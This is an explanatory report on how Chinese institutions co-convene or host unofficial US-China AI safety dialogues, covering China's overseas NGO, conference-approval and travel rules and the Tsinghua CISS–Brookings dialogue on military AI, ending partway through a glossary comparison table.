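# Chinese co-conveners and host institutions in unofficial AI safety dialogues

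## What a Chinese co-convener does and who fills the role

Unofficial dialogues on AI safety are closed meetings where scientists, policy specialists and former officials from several countries discuss the risks of advanced AI. Chinese and Western organisations have held several since 2023, often with a Chinese institution as joint organiser. That institution may help choose the subject, bring the Chinese participants, arrange the venue and report the results to people in government. How much of the decision-making it shares with the foreign organiser varies from one dialogue to another.

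Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part and in what capacity. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials speak for themselves. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Track II dialogue as informal contact between private citizens or groups. A Track 1.5 dialogue is also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a private capacity.

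The distinction between official and unofficial dialogue is somewhat less clear where China is involved. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than American participants. These connections may limit what Chinese participants can say, and they affect how foreigners interpret them. The researchers do not consider this a reason to exclude anyone. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms, also had closer ties to their government than the American participants did.

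### Official talks, 2023 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments held only one formal round of talks on AI before 2026. A former Biden administration official recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China was at first unreceptive to American requests for such talks, partly because of export controls. Presidents Biden and Xi then agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and the two teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to a Fudan University history of the talks.

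The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science ministry, planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry among the agencies supporting the Chinese side. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) judge that the meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. There was no second round. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Biden and Xi did agree later in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

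The same former official told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety altogether. AI Safety in China noted that when Trump and Xi met in 2025, Xi spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up. Talks resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments.

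Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but in July Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported a plan for September. Bessent would lead for the United States, and China was still deciding which ministries should take part. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September with an agreement on a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and promised the next meeting by November. China's foreign ministry kept calling it an artificial intelligence dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the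 November talks as inaugural, so accounts differ on whether a first round had already happened.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain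 chip row* found no major breakthrough. None of these reports describes a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round took place. The two leaders were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why unofficial dialogues multiplied, and how many there are

For two of the three years after San Francisco, the two governments had no working channel of their own on AI risk. In 2023, Guest and colleagues had already traced demand for some kind of channel to the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They focused on the United States and China because both are among the leaders in building powerful systems, and because their badly strained relations make them less likely to share safety information by default. Expert networks seemed to have helped with nuclear arms control in similar conditions. An unofficial meeting is also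 less demanding for a government than a summit, because nobody present can commit it to anything.

According to Guest and Williams, some American policymakers complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. The complaint is about dialogues in general, but a version of it could also be made against a foreign organiser who gives up part of an agenda to secure a Chinese partner.

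The best available count is about a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke gave that figure in September 2026. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives no source for the number and lists no meetings. The number could refer to separate meetings or to whole series, some of which have met several times. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, had published its own survey of these dialogues by the spring of 2024, too early to establish a figure for 2026. Any such count would miss unannounced talks, so twelve is safer as a rough minimum than as a total.

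### Who holds which role

Guest and colleagues use "organizers" for everyone who organises, funds or facilitates a dialogue. That suits a manual of good practice, but it doesn't show who controls what. A convener decides to hold the meeting, invites people and sets the agenda. A co-convener shares those decisions with another organisation. A host institution provides the venue and local arrangements, and may also have a say over the agenda and guests. A funder pays for the dialogue, and a facilitator runs the discussion. One organisation can fill several of these roles at once, and a Chinese "co-host" listed in a programme may be a full co-convener or a university that only lent a conference room.

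A Chinese co-convener's control over the guest list depends mostly on whether the organisers invite delegations or individuals. In the delegation model, each side's convener chooses its own team, so the Chinese co-convener picks half the participants and its foreign counterpart has little standing to object. If the organisers invite people individually, the co-convener has to negotiate over each name, Chinese or foreign.

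### One meeting from start to finish

Organisers first have to agree on a subject, and a Chinese co-convener can block one simply by declining to take part. Foreign organisers also have their own reasons to keep the subject narrow. Guest and colleagues favour catastrophic accidents as a topic and advise against dwelling on military uses, which tend to turn a discussion into a contest. Guest and Williams worry about leaking know-how that would help a rival build more dangerous systems, or information about how capable a country's systems already are. They suggest safer topics, such as how developers test models before release, or which "red lines" nobody should cross.

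Chinese scholars also ask for a narrow agenda, though for different reasons. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and urged both countries towards "narrow, issue-specific areas". Her comments appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, TAG24 reported. Both were discussing official talks, but their preferences probably also apply to the unofficial AI dialogue that CISS runs with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

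Whoever drafts the agenda turns a subject into sessions, papers and questions, and can easily frame them badly. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined, according to AI Safety in China. Guest and Williams recommend the "Responsible Scaling Policy" as a topic. American AI companies devised this type of commitment to tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, so a session built around it could draw the same objection. A Chinese co-convener would see the problem in the draft and could have the session changed or removed, while a host institution with no share in the agenda could only offer advice.

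Guest and colleagues want participants who will engage constructively. They would also consider including some from third countries, to make the dialogue feel less like a contest between two powers, and mixing returning participants with new ones. A foreign organiser can judge most of this for Americans and Europeans, but for Chinese participants it needs someone who can tell which scientists have influence with a ministry and which just speak good English. Even without a formal vote, the Chinese partner may in effect decide which Chinese participants are invited, because an outsider has few ways to check its advice.

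A Chinese partner's strongest leverage comes from approvals. A foreign NGO without a registered office in mainland China must carry out a temporary activity there through a Chinese partner unit, so a partner that withdraws can stop the event. Organisers can instead meet elsewhere, and Guest and colleagues mention Singapore and Switzerland as being on fairly good terms with both countries. A meeting there needs no partner unit, but Chinese participants must still be able to travel to it.

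The Chinese side usually gets less power from money than from approvals, at least where the Chinese partner is independent of the state. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". China has hundreds of billionaires, but the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership, and the country has no counterpart to Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety. A non-state co-convener will therefore often look abroad for money or charge for other services, while a state-backed one can draw on its own budget. Foreign funders gain some influence this way, but their money can make the dialogue look partisan. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to seek non-partisan funding so that neither country suspects the dialogue of serving the other.

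During the meeting, the chair or facilitator decides when to let an argument continue and when to move on. Good facilitators point out when two people are talking past each other, supply technical findings that some participants lack, and split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Two chairs, one from each side, share this power. A Chinese partner can also help with language, which matters because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a session on one can drift into the other without anyone noticing. Translators and the glossaries of key terms that Guest and colleagues recommend also help.

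Publication requires agreement on what was said, who was there, and what the group concluded. Many closed meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Organisers may also keep some or all of the names private, which makes it easier for some people to attend but harder for outsiders to judge the result. Both conveners must approve a joint statement, so either can block it or weaken its wording. The foreign organiser could publish a summary alone, but that would put the next meeting at some risk. Chinese partners publish too, as CISS did with an interim report on its dialogue with Brookings.

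The last task is briefing governments, and the foreign organiser has almost no control over how this happens on the Chinese side. The Chinese partner chooses whom to tell and what to stress. Knowing whom to tell takes skill. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating advanced models or discussing them with Beijing, and that responsibility in China is similarly divided among ministries, regulators, security services and the army. Briefings also carry some risk, since officials may mistake a private one for an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. According to AI Safety in China, the views of Chinese experts help shape the domestic debate. This is plausible, but the claim comes from an organisation with a stake in such exchanges, and the public record rarely shows which officials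 read what.

### The Chinese institutions

University centres are the most familiar partners for a Western think tank. CISS, at Tsinghua in Beijing, works on international security, including AI. Fudan University in Shanghai has a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director. Scholars at these centres publish in English and comment on official talks under their own names.

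The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is unusual among state-backed laboratories and academies because it builds advanced models itself. Guest and colleagues describe it as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central government and the city of Beijing, and they doubt that the United States has an equivalent. BAAI brings scientists to the dialogues, while the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign-policy think tank, bring policy researchers. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of CASS called for reviving official AI talks, which the leaders agreed to do four months later.

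Concordia AI is the main non-state body in the field. According to its *Special Edition* (2025), it has held its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event with strong political backing that has become a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Such an organisation can focus entirely on AI safety, but it has no ministry's backing and little domestic funding.

The newest bodies exist partly to give foreigners someone to talk to. China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, after Britain, the United States and other countries had set up government AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to those institutes. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a single institute led by the scientist Yi Zeng, and its English abbreviation,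 Beijing-AISI, matches those of the foreign institutes. A foreign organiser still has to establish with each body separately who may choose a guest or remove a session from the agenda, because its status as a counterpart does little to settle this.

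## Chinese rules on foreign organisers, conferences and travel

Two sets of rules can apply to a foreign organiser's meeting in mainland China, one for overseas NGOs and one for international conferences. A Chinese institution has to handle the paperwork for both. For a meeting abroad, the relevant rules cover Chinese participants' travel.

### The overseas NGO law

China's law on the activities of overseas NGOs has been in force since 1 January 2017. NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law* names the Ministry of Public Security as the law's main drafter and lists one amendment, in November 2017. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018) gives the original 2016 wording in an official English translation. The law covers foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profit organisations established outside the mainland. To work in the mainland, they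 must either register a representative office or file each temporary activity with the police. Otherwise, they may not act there or pay anyone else to act there on their behalf.

The law limits a temporary activity to one year but doesn't define "temporary activity". According to ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs*, officials familiar with the law look at whether the foreign NGO is paying, whether it will publicise the event or its results, and whether any foreign participants are acting in its name. An NGO that pays nothing may still have to file if the other two conditions hold. Track II participants attend in a personal capacity, which should help on the last point, but the organiser's own staff still act in its name, and most organisers want to publish something.

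An event's subject also matters, because the law allows work in fields such as science, education and economics but bans "political activities" without defining them. A workshop on testing AI models fits fairly easily under science, while one on military AI is harder to place. ChinaFile's categories of NGO work in China include technology and international relations, so neither workshop's subject seems to rule out a filing by itself.

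Under Article 16, four kinds of body can act as the required Chinese partner unit: state organs, people's organisations such as the All-China Women's Federation, public institutions such as state universities, and registered social organisations. A Beijing police official told foreign NGOs in November 2018 that companies and individuals do not qualify, so whether Concordia AI qualifies depends on its legal form. ChinaFile found no official list of approved partners.

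The partner does the filing, and some police offices refuse to deal with the foreign NGO directly. At least 15 days before the activity begins, the partner must give the local registration authority, which is part of the police, the following documents:

- proof that the NGO legally exists
- a written agreement between the NGO and the partner
- the activity's name, purpose, place and duration
- evidence of the costs and funding, with the partner's bank details
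- any approvals that the partner itself needs

Foreign money for the event has to go through the partner's bank account. The police must also receive a written report within 30 days of the event's end, covering what happened and how the organisers spent the money.

The 15-day deadline is strict. The Beijing official said that his office could shorten it only for disaster relief, and that late filing had caused many refusals. ChinaFile knew of no filing that the police had publicly and officially rejected because of its content, but a filing can fail before it reaches the police. The NGO may not find a willing partner, or the partner's supervising body may decline to stamp the form. In either case, there is no official refusal to count or appeal. Much of ChinaFile's information dates from 2018 and early 2019, so practice may have changed.

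The police can order the organisers of an unfiled activity to stop, can confiscate property and, in serious cases, can detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. A Chinese institution that knowingly cooperates faces the same penalties, so it has a strong reason to insist on filing. Detention can last up to 15 days if an NGO funds political activities or illegally obtains state secrets, and the Ministry of Public Security can then bar the organisation from the mainland permanently. Lesser violations can lead to a five-year ban. None of these sources records a penalty for an unfiled expert workshop, so it is unknown how strictly the police enforce the law against small closed meetings.

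### The exception for universities and research institutes

Article 53 of the NGO law lets overseas schools, hospitals, academic organisations and research institutes in natural science and engineering work with their Chinese counterparts under other state regulations, without a filing. A foreign university and a Chinese one can therefore hold a joint workshop outside the NGO law. The article does not mention think tanks, which the law expressly covers elsewhere, so a foreign think tank that meets with a Chinese university apparently still has to file. Similarly, ChinaFile considers a foreign school that works with a Chinese NGO to be covered by the law. A non-profit research group might call itself an "academic organisation", but the law doesn't define that term.

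Peking University's *北京大学与境外非政府组织合作活动备案管理办法（试行）*, a set of trial rules from November 2020, allows a short notice to the police ten days ahead, in place of a full filing, for events that an NGO attends as a guest. Chinese universities must be the only organisers, and the Chinese side must pay. The two sides must not have already signed a formal agreement on the event, and documents from it must not appear in the NGO's name. An NGO that meets these conditions gives up much of what makes it a convener. The notice must also list the foreign participants' names, employers, positions and identity document numbers, whereas the full filing form requires such details only for the people in charge.

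### Approval for conferences

Conference approval is a separate requirement that can apply even where Article 53 removes the need to file. It is based on a joint notice from the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院在华举办国际会议经费管理办法 (暂行)* (2017) cites this notice as a basis for the academy's own conference funding rules. Universities follow implementing rules that the Ministry of Education issued in 2006. These still seem to be in use, since Changzhou University's *常州大学国际会议管理办法（试行）* (2025) cites them as a basis for its own rules.

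An undated version of the ministry's rules appears in China University of Mining and Technology's *在华举办国际会议管理办法的实施细则*. Under these rules, a university cannot approve an international conference by itself. The ministry approves ordinary conferences, including bilateral meetings, and sends major ones to the State Council. A social science conference is major if it has at least 100 foreign guests or 400 participants. For natural science, the thresholds are 300 and 800. A meeting of any size is major if it concerns China's core interests or a major sensitive issue. The ministry must also consult the Foreign Ministry or another ministry in writing about any meeting that touches on sensitive questions or ideology, or that includes foreign journalists, diplomats or guests such as American and European legislators. The rules don't define a sensitive question, and a workshop on AI with Americans might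 well touch on one.

Former officials, who are central to Track II dialogues, are particularly difficult to invite. Tsinghua University's guide to conference approval, *国际会议正式报批管理*, classes a high-level conference as major if the guests include a serving or former foreign official of vice-minister rank or above. Peking University's *北京大学关于在华举办国际学术会议的规定* (2022) is stricter. In principle, the university does not invite serving or former foreign dignitaries or diplomats, and exceptions need advance approval. *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019), from the university's School of International Studies, adds serving foreign officials and military personnel to the list. A Track 1.5 dialogue on campus would therefore need exceptions for some of the foreign officials taking part.

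Universities differ on which small meetings their rules cover. Tsinghua includes any meeting with participants from two or more countries. Peking University sets the threshold at three countries but applies the same rules to bilateral meetings. China University of Mining and Technology's *中国矿业大学关于在华举办国际会议的管理细则* excludes lectures, courtesy visits and bilateral or multilateral "internal working talks". A closed meeting of 25 experts might count as working talks there, but neither Tsinghua's guide nor Peking University's rules have such an exception.

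Conference applications need much more notice than the NGO filing. At Tsinghua, an ordinary application must reach the ministry at least three months before the university announces or promises the meeting, and a major or sensitive one at least four, so a Tsinghua centre cannot promise a foreign organiser a conference and seek approval afterwards. Learned societies may move faster, because the China Association for Science and Technology's *中国科协国际合作部关于进一步规范在华举办国际会议申报工作的通知* (2023) calls for only one month's notice for conferences that the association can approve itself.

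Tsinghua's application includes the agenda and a list of participants with their employers, positions and, for foreigners, nationality. If an overseas NGO is taking part or paying, the application must also describe it. After approval, the name, theme, size, place and date are in principle fixed, and changing them requires a new application at least two months before the original date. Staff at several levels, including the department's secrecy officer, can send the application back or end it.

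Tsinghua's organisers also sign a secrecy pledge, promising to keep track of what participants say during the meeting and to report any leaks or sensitive content to the university. At a meeting under the Chatham House rule, the Chinese organiser could therefore have conflicting duties. It is unclear how often organisers make such reports. A foreign organiser would do well to ask about this reporting before telling guests that the discussion is confidential.

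### Permission to travel abroad

When a meeting is held outside China, the approval requirements apply to Chinese participants' travel rather than to the event. Peking University's NGO rules mention a separate approval process for official visits abroad. Under Tsinghua University's *学生因公出国（境）任务申请（含在线参会）表*, students apply with a copy of their invitation letter, and those with access to secrets sign a pledge before leaving and complete a record of the trip when they return. Students use the same system to apply to attend meetings online, so a video call may still require an application. The form does not cover professors or staff of state bodies, whose procedures probably vary with their employer and seniority.

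Press reports describe tighter controls on AI experts. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going, because of concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any foreign trip. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relied on unnamed sources, who said that the authorities chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Prominent university researchers and executives of state companies had faced restrictions for years.

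By September the travel approval requirement also covered some spouses and children, even for short trips, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) in The Business Times, which also carried a Bloomberg report. Nobody outside government knows how many people are on the list, and the industry ministry did not respond to either report. The reports do not cite a published rule requiring the approvals, so a foreign organiser may not know that a guest needs permission until the guest says so.

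A separate regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for this ban, though it limits some others to three years. The authorities normally have to notify the person in writing, but need not do so where national security is at stake, so a dialogue participant could in principle first learn of a ban at the airport.

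The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) conclude in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation adds no general requirement for approval to leave China, although it links export control more closely to travel. For most academics, their employer's approval probably matters more. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will not know how China uses these powers until there are cases. Researchers who plan to discuss unpublished technical work abroad have some reason to be careful in the meantime.

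### One workshop, in Beijing or Singapore

Suppose a US non-profit with no office in China plans a two-day workshop on testing AI models for 25 people, 12 of them Chinese. It will pay half the costs and publish a summary in its own name. In the Beijing version, its partner is a centre at Peking University and the workshop starts on 15 June.

The centre must apply for conference approval by 15 February. The department's Party and foreign-affairs heads check the academic content, ideology and secrecy. A research office, the international office, the Party's propaganda department and a university leader then review the application before it goes to the Ministry of Education. The university cannot issue the invitation letters that foreign guests use to apply for visas until the ministry approves. The NGO filing needs a second round of signatures, including one from the finance office, and the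 centre must complete the filing with the Beijing police by 31 May. A report to the police is due in mid-July, and a conference summary is due a month later.

None of this applies in Singapore, provided the non-profit does not fund preparatory work in the mainland. If it paid the Peking University centre to recruit participants or hold a planning meeting in Beijing, the NGO law might apply again. For a meeting in Singapore, each Chinese participant would have to arrange their own travel.

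| Permission | Beijing | Singapore | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference approval | Yes | No | University offices; Ministry of Education |
| NGO filing | Yes | No, unless the non-profit funds work in the mainland | University offices; the university's supervising body; Beijing police |
| Chinese visas for foreign guests | Yes, where nationality requires one | No | Chinese visa and immigration authorities |
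| Official travel approval | No | Probably, for staff of universities and state bodies | The employer, possibly a higher authority |
| Special approval for key AI staff | No | Yes, for people the authorities have notified | Government agencies that the press has not named |

An exit ban could also stop any Chinese participant from travelling to Singapore. If the partner were BAAI, the American non-profit would also have to check US export restrictions for a meeting in either city.

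A single refusal from the university or the ministry can stop a whole workshop in Beijing, and officials see the agenda and guest list months ahead. If the workshop is in Singapore, no Chinese office has to approve the agenda as a whole, and the organiser usually loses only one participant to a refusal. The non-profit keeps more control there but may lose the guests it most wants. A DeepSeek engineer who needs special approval to fly to Singapore could take part in Beijing without it, though a former American deputy secretary would be easier to invite to Singapore.

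## Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings dialogue

CISS and the Brookings Institution run the longest-standing of these dialogues. The dialogue began in October 2019 and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings describes the subject as AI in national security, while CISS uses "international security". For most of the dialogue's history, both terms have mainly meant military AI: autonomous weapons, accidents that escalate, and human control of nuclear decisions.

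### Fourteen rounds since 2019

Members of both teams recounted the dialogue's history at a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Xiao Qian recalled that CISS held a session on AI governance in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Brookings then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister, evidently CISS's founding chair Fu Ying, about holding a US-China dialogue.

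Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, said it began around 2018. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had recently beaten the best human players. People in Beijing and Washington were talking about an arms race, and the two countries had few ways to discuss it. Meserole wanted to start with the two leading powers because he thought nuclear norms had first developed bilaterally and then spread.

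Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, told the webinar that the dialogue grew out of his conversation with "a very senior leader". The three accounts are compatible, but Xiao's is the most specific. By her account, Brookings approached an institution that was already bringing foreign AI experts together, so CISS had more to offer than a venue.

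The teams hold in-person rounds in third countries and met online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (spring 2024) calls these countries "neutral", although at least three rounds took place in Munich and Germany is an American ally. Munich's annual security conference already attracts many of the kinds of people the organisers want. Meeting abroad probably also spares CISS some of the approvals Tsinghua requires for conferences with senior former officials. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration.

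CISS posts short notices about the rounds. Fu Ying and Brookings president Cecilia Rouse spoke at the twelfth, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Kahl and CISS's director, Da Wei, spoke at the thirteenth, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the highest attendance of the three notices.

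| Round | Date | Place | Participants | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | Not stated | First six glossary terms |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Nearly 40 | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | More than 30 | Ranking AI risks; loss of control |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | More than 40 | Loss of control; ranking AI risks; misuse by non-state actors |

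The participants have met regularly but made uneven progress. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings's China centre, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden gains. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly".

The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, fund the dialogue. Kahl said that it would not be possible without Minderoo. It is unclear how much either body has given, or whether CISS pays any of the costs. Private funding helps reduce the suspicion that a dialogue serves one government, which Guest and colleagues warned about, but private funders have aims too. Forrest used his opening remarks at the webinar to promote the slogan "no harm to citizens" and to argue that AI could direct attacks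 at military decision-makers instead of civilians. Protecting civilians is a prominent theme in the dialogue's publications, but it is also a basic principle of the law of war, so its prominence is weak evidence of a funder's influence.

### CISS and its links to government

CISS was less than a year old when the dialogue began, but its founding chair, Fu Ying, had far more political standing than the centre. According to the biography in Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu had previously been a vice foreign minister, ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and chair of the national legislature's foreign affairs committee. Xiao Qian has taken part since the first round and speaks publicly about the project more often than anyone else on the Chinese side.

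The centre also works for the government. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a profile of CISS that describes research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, and presents it as a contribution to policy. The ministries probably read at least some of this research, which gives American participants a better chance of reaching Chinese officials through CISS than through an ordinary academic seminar.

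CISS's links to the military matter just as much for this subject. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese half of the dialogue's glossary, names 14 people in the working group that wrote it. Two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the PLA's National Defense University. An American think tank would have trouble assembling such a group on its own. Fu's standing probably also reassures Chinese participants that they can discuss weapons with Americans without damaging their careers, though none has said so publicly.

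These links make it harder to treat the Chinese team as independent. Professors at a military university work for the armed forces, so they are closer to serving officials than the term "Track II" suggests. The glossary doesn't show whether they attended the rounds in person. On the American side, Kahl, Hass and the technology specialist R. David Edelman have all left government. Guest and colleagues expected this imbalance between Chinese and American participants.

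Fu's own writing stays close to official policy. She credits Xi Jinping's diplomatic thought with guiding China's approach to AI governance and accuses the United States of obstructing Chinese technology. She does not criticise Chinese policy. An American who hears an argument from CISS may therefore struggle to tell whether the speaker believes it, is passing on a government position, or both.

Members of the team sometimes disagree with each other. Lu Chuanying, then a nonresident fellow at CISS, said at the webinar that he was speaking only for himself and that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed the opposite. Xiao has also mildly criticised Beijing's tactics. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual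 Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that China had not published a clear agenda for the renewed official talks and had let the United States propose many of the items. Officials may not have minded this criticism.

CISS also has other foreign partners. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Switzerland, held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CISS also held an online US-China meeting on AI with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). If the Brookings dialogue ended, CISS would still have contacts in Europe and the United States, which gives it some leverage.

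### How the two teams divide control

The dialogue uses the delegation model. Kahl leads the American team, and CISS draws on a pool of Chinese experts, which Xiao put at 20 to 30 people. Not all of them attend every round, but they meet among themselves between rounds to discuss military technology. The arrangement gives Brookings access to people it might never have found, but Brookings has to accept CISS's judgement about them.

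It is less clear how the organisers agree on the agenda for each round, but some of their working methods are public. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. A side that believes the other is ignoring such failures and rushing ahead has a reason to cut corners on safety too. Written evidence that the other side's experts understood the problem weakened this reason to rush, at least among the people who read the memos.

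The teams also took turns writing scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed some of the American ones, on topics such as an accidental attack by an AI-enabled weapon, or AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The early scenarios were simple hypotheticals for discussion, but the in-person rounds later included games in which Chinese and American participants played on the same team.

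Taking turns lets each organiser raise what worries it most without first persuading the other. Brookings may spend part of a round on a scenario it would not have chosen, but it learns which dangers the Chinese team takes most seriously. Schneider found the differences between the two sides' scenarios informative in themselves.

Another concession, made by both sides, was to keep the talks private. They agreed to this at the start and published nothing for several years. Meserole believes this made people more willing to speak. The privacy also means little outside evidence exists about the first rounds, when the participants were working out what they could discuss.

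When the organisers did begin to publish, they mostly did so separately. The Chinese counterpart to Brookings' spring 2024 account is Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report dated 6 April. Both describe areas of agreement after nine rounds. Publishing separately means neither organiser needs the other's approval, but it also leaves outsiders with no jointly approved text to check either version against.

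*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a later publication, includes contributions from both teams. Melanie Sisson, an American member of the dialogue, proposes a way to analyse military crises that AI causes or worsens, dividing them into initiation, action, effect and response. She then asks whether governments should decide which causes to address first by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon a technology will be ready for use. Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao respond. Sun favours a mixture that starts with mature technologies and keeps watch on new ones, while Xiao puts more weight on mutual distrust and American technology restrictions. Sisson framed the question and had the last word, but the Chinese authors could move the discussion towards their own concerns under their own names.

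### The glossary

The glossary is the dialogue's most substantial public product. Early in the talks, participants found they were using the same English words for different things. Xiao took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of work. The AI teams chose a less demanding format, in which they agreed on a list of terms and each side compiled its own definitions, largely from its government's publications.

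At the Munich round in February 2024, the teams compared their first six terms, which covered weapons in general, lethality, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, the difference between autonomy and automation, and how people work with machines. The two full glossaries followed later that year. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) relies heavily on Pentagon documents, while the Chinese version uses PLA reference works, national technical standards and papers China has submitted to the United Nations. Where official definitions were missing or unsuitable, the experts used academic sources or wrote their own definitions. The American experts state that none of their definitions is official.

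The entries for autonomous weapons show how much the official positions differ. The American entry comes from a 2023 Pentagon directive, and the Chinese entry from a 2022 working paper for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
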